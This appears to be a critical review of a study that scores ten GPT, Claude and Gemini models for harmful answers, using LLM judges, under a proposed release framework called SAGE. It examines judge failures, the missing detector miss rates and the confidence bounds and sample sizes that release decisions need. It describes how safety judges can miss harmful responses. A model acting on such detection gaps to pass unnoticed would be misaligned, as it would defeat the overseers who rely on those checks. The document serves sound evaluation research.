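Four of the ten models were GPT models, four were Claude and two were Gemini. Each received the same 84 cases. Of these, 36 were direct harmful requests across six areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and fraud. Another 18 were harmless requests that look sensitive, and 6 were ambiguous. The remaining 24 were 12 harmful requests, each in two formats. Each model answered each case once, without tools or conversation history.

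Of the 840 calls, 794 produced a response and 46 ended in an error. Two language models from other companies were supposed to judge each response without knowing which model had written it. Only 449 of the 1,588 attempted judgments succeeded. They covered 375 responses, so more than half had no judgment and only 74 had two.

Eslamimehr attributes the missing judgments to technical failures that clustered in time, and leaves the gaps unfilled. That is better than guessing, but the results therefore describe only the responses that received a judgment. Two Claude Opus models had no judged responses in the chemical and biological area, so they have no overall score.

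Harm scores run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and other responses score higher the more specific, usable and convincing their harmful content is. Average scores for the eight models with complete coverage ranged from 0 to 0.033. The models differed much more in how helpful they were on harmless requests and how well they offered safe alternatives.

Before the main run, three judges scored 39 examples from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures whether a response gives useful help with a forbidden request. Their median scores had a rank correlation of 0.578 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean the same order. The average error was 0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than five times the highest average harm score in the study. Errors on single responses can partly cancel in an average, so the study's averages may still be useful. But neither the correlation nor the average error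 gives the miss rate, which is the share of harmful responses that the judges scored as harmless.

Eslamimehr reports no miss rate for any detector and no value for γ, although the framework requires developers to estimate both before release. The results of a simple phrase matcher "diverged materially" from the judges' scores, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed to calculate their overlap. The paper also lists a 2% chance of an unsafe response in a table of formal checks, but that figure is the product of two illustrative constants, 0.50 and 0.04, and does not describe a real system.

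Eslamimehr acknowledges most of these limits, stating that the observed harm range "is not an upper bound on operational assistance" and that the cases cannot establish the probability of very rare events. Sampling only one answer per request can miss an occasional harmful answer, and the fixed requests don't represent attackers who adapt.

A proposed follow-up would use 600 harmful requests and 600 harmless ones, with repeated answers, longer conversations and tools in a sealed environment. Its main test concerns the gap between the safest and least safe models. Experts would also review a sample of the responses that the judges had passed, which matters more for the bounds because it could supply the first measured miss rate for SAGE's judges.

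### The evidence its release rule needs

SAGE allows a model to go live only if an unexpired document with a valid signature shows that the model's measured risk in each of the six areas is at or below a stated limit. No blocking problems can remain unresolved, and access controls, monitoring, rollback, security review and independent approval must all be in place. Any material change to the model or its setup cancels the permission.

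The rule doesn't specify whether "measured risk" is an average or an upper confidence limit, and which models pass depends on that choice. When Eslamimehr illustrates the idea with the study's average harm scores and a limit of zero, four models pass. Yet each model received an average of only six direct harmful requests per area. Even if all six responses were harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses would be 39%. A model needed only one judged response to a harmful request in each area to get an overall score, and one harmless response gives an upper limit of 95%.

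*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, gives a stricter definition. The developer sets the highest tolerable rate before testing, and the evidence supports the claim only if the upper confidence limit is at or below that rate. Otherwise the claim is unresolved, and no one may treat it as safe. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions, but this definition uses ordinary statistics and would close the gap in SAGE's rule.

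With a limit of 0.1% in each area, the developer would need 2,995 harmless responses per area, or about 18,000 in all. If it only needs to decide whether to release the model, it does not have to divide the 5% among the six areas. If one area is above its limit, the model can be released only if the test for that area wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Publishing all six limits as a joint 95% claim would take about 4,800 responses per area.

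Those totals assume that the judges recognise every harmful response. If they are known to catch at least 80%, the requirement for a release decision rises from 2,995 to about 3,740 per area. The signed document would also have to define the risk it limits. The rate of harmful responses to harmful requests describes the model, while the undetected harm rate describes the model and its detectors together in real traffic. Limiting the undetected harm rate would require either a direct audit or the full calculation, including a measured γ.
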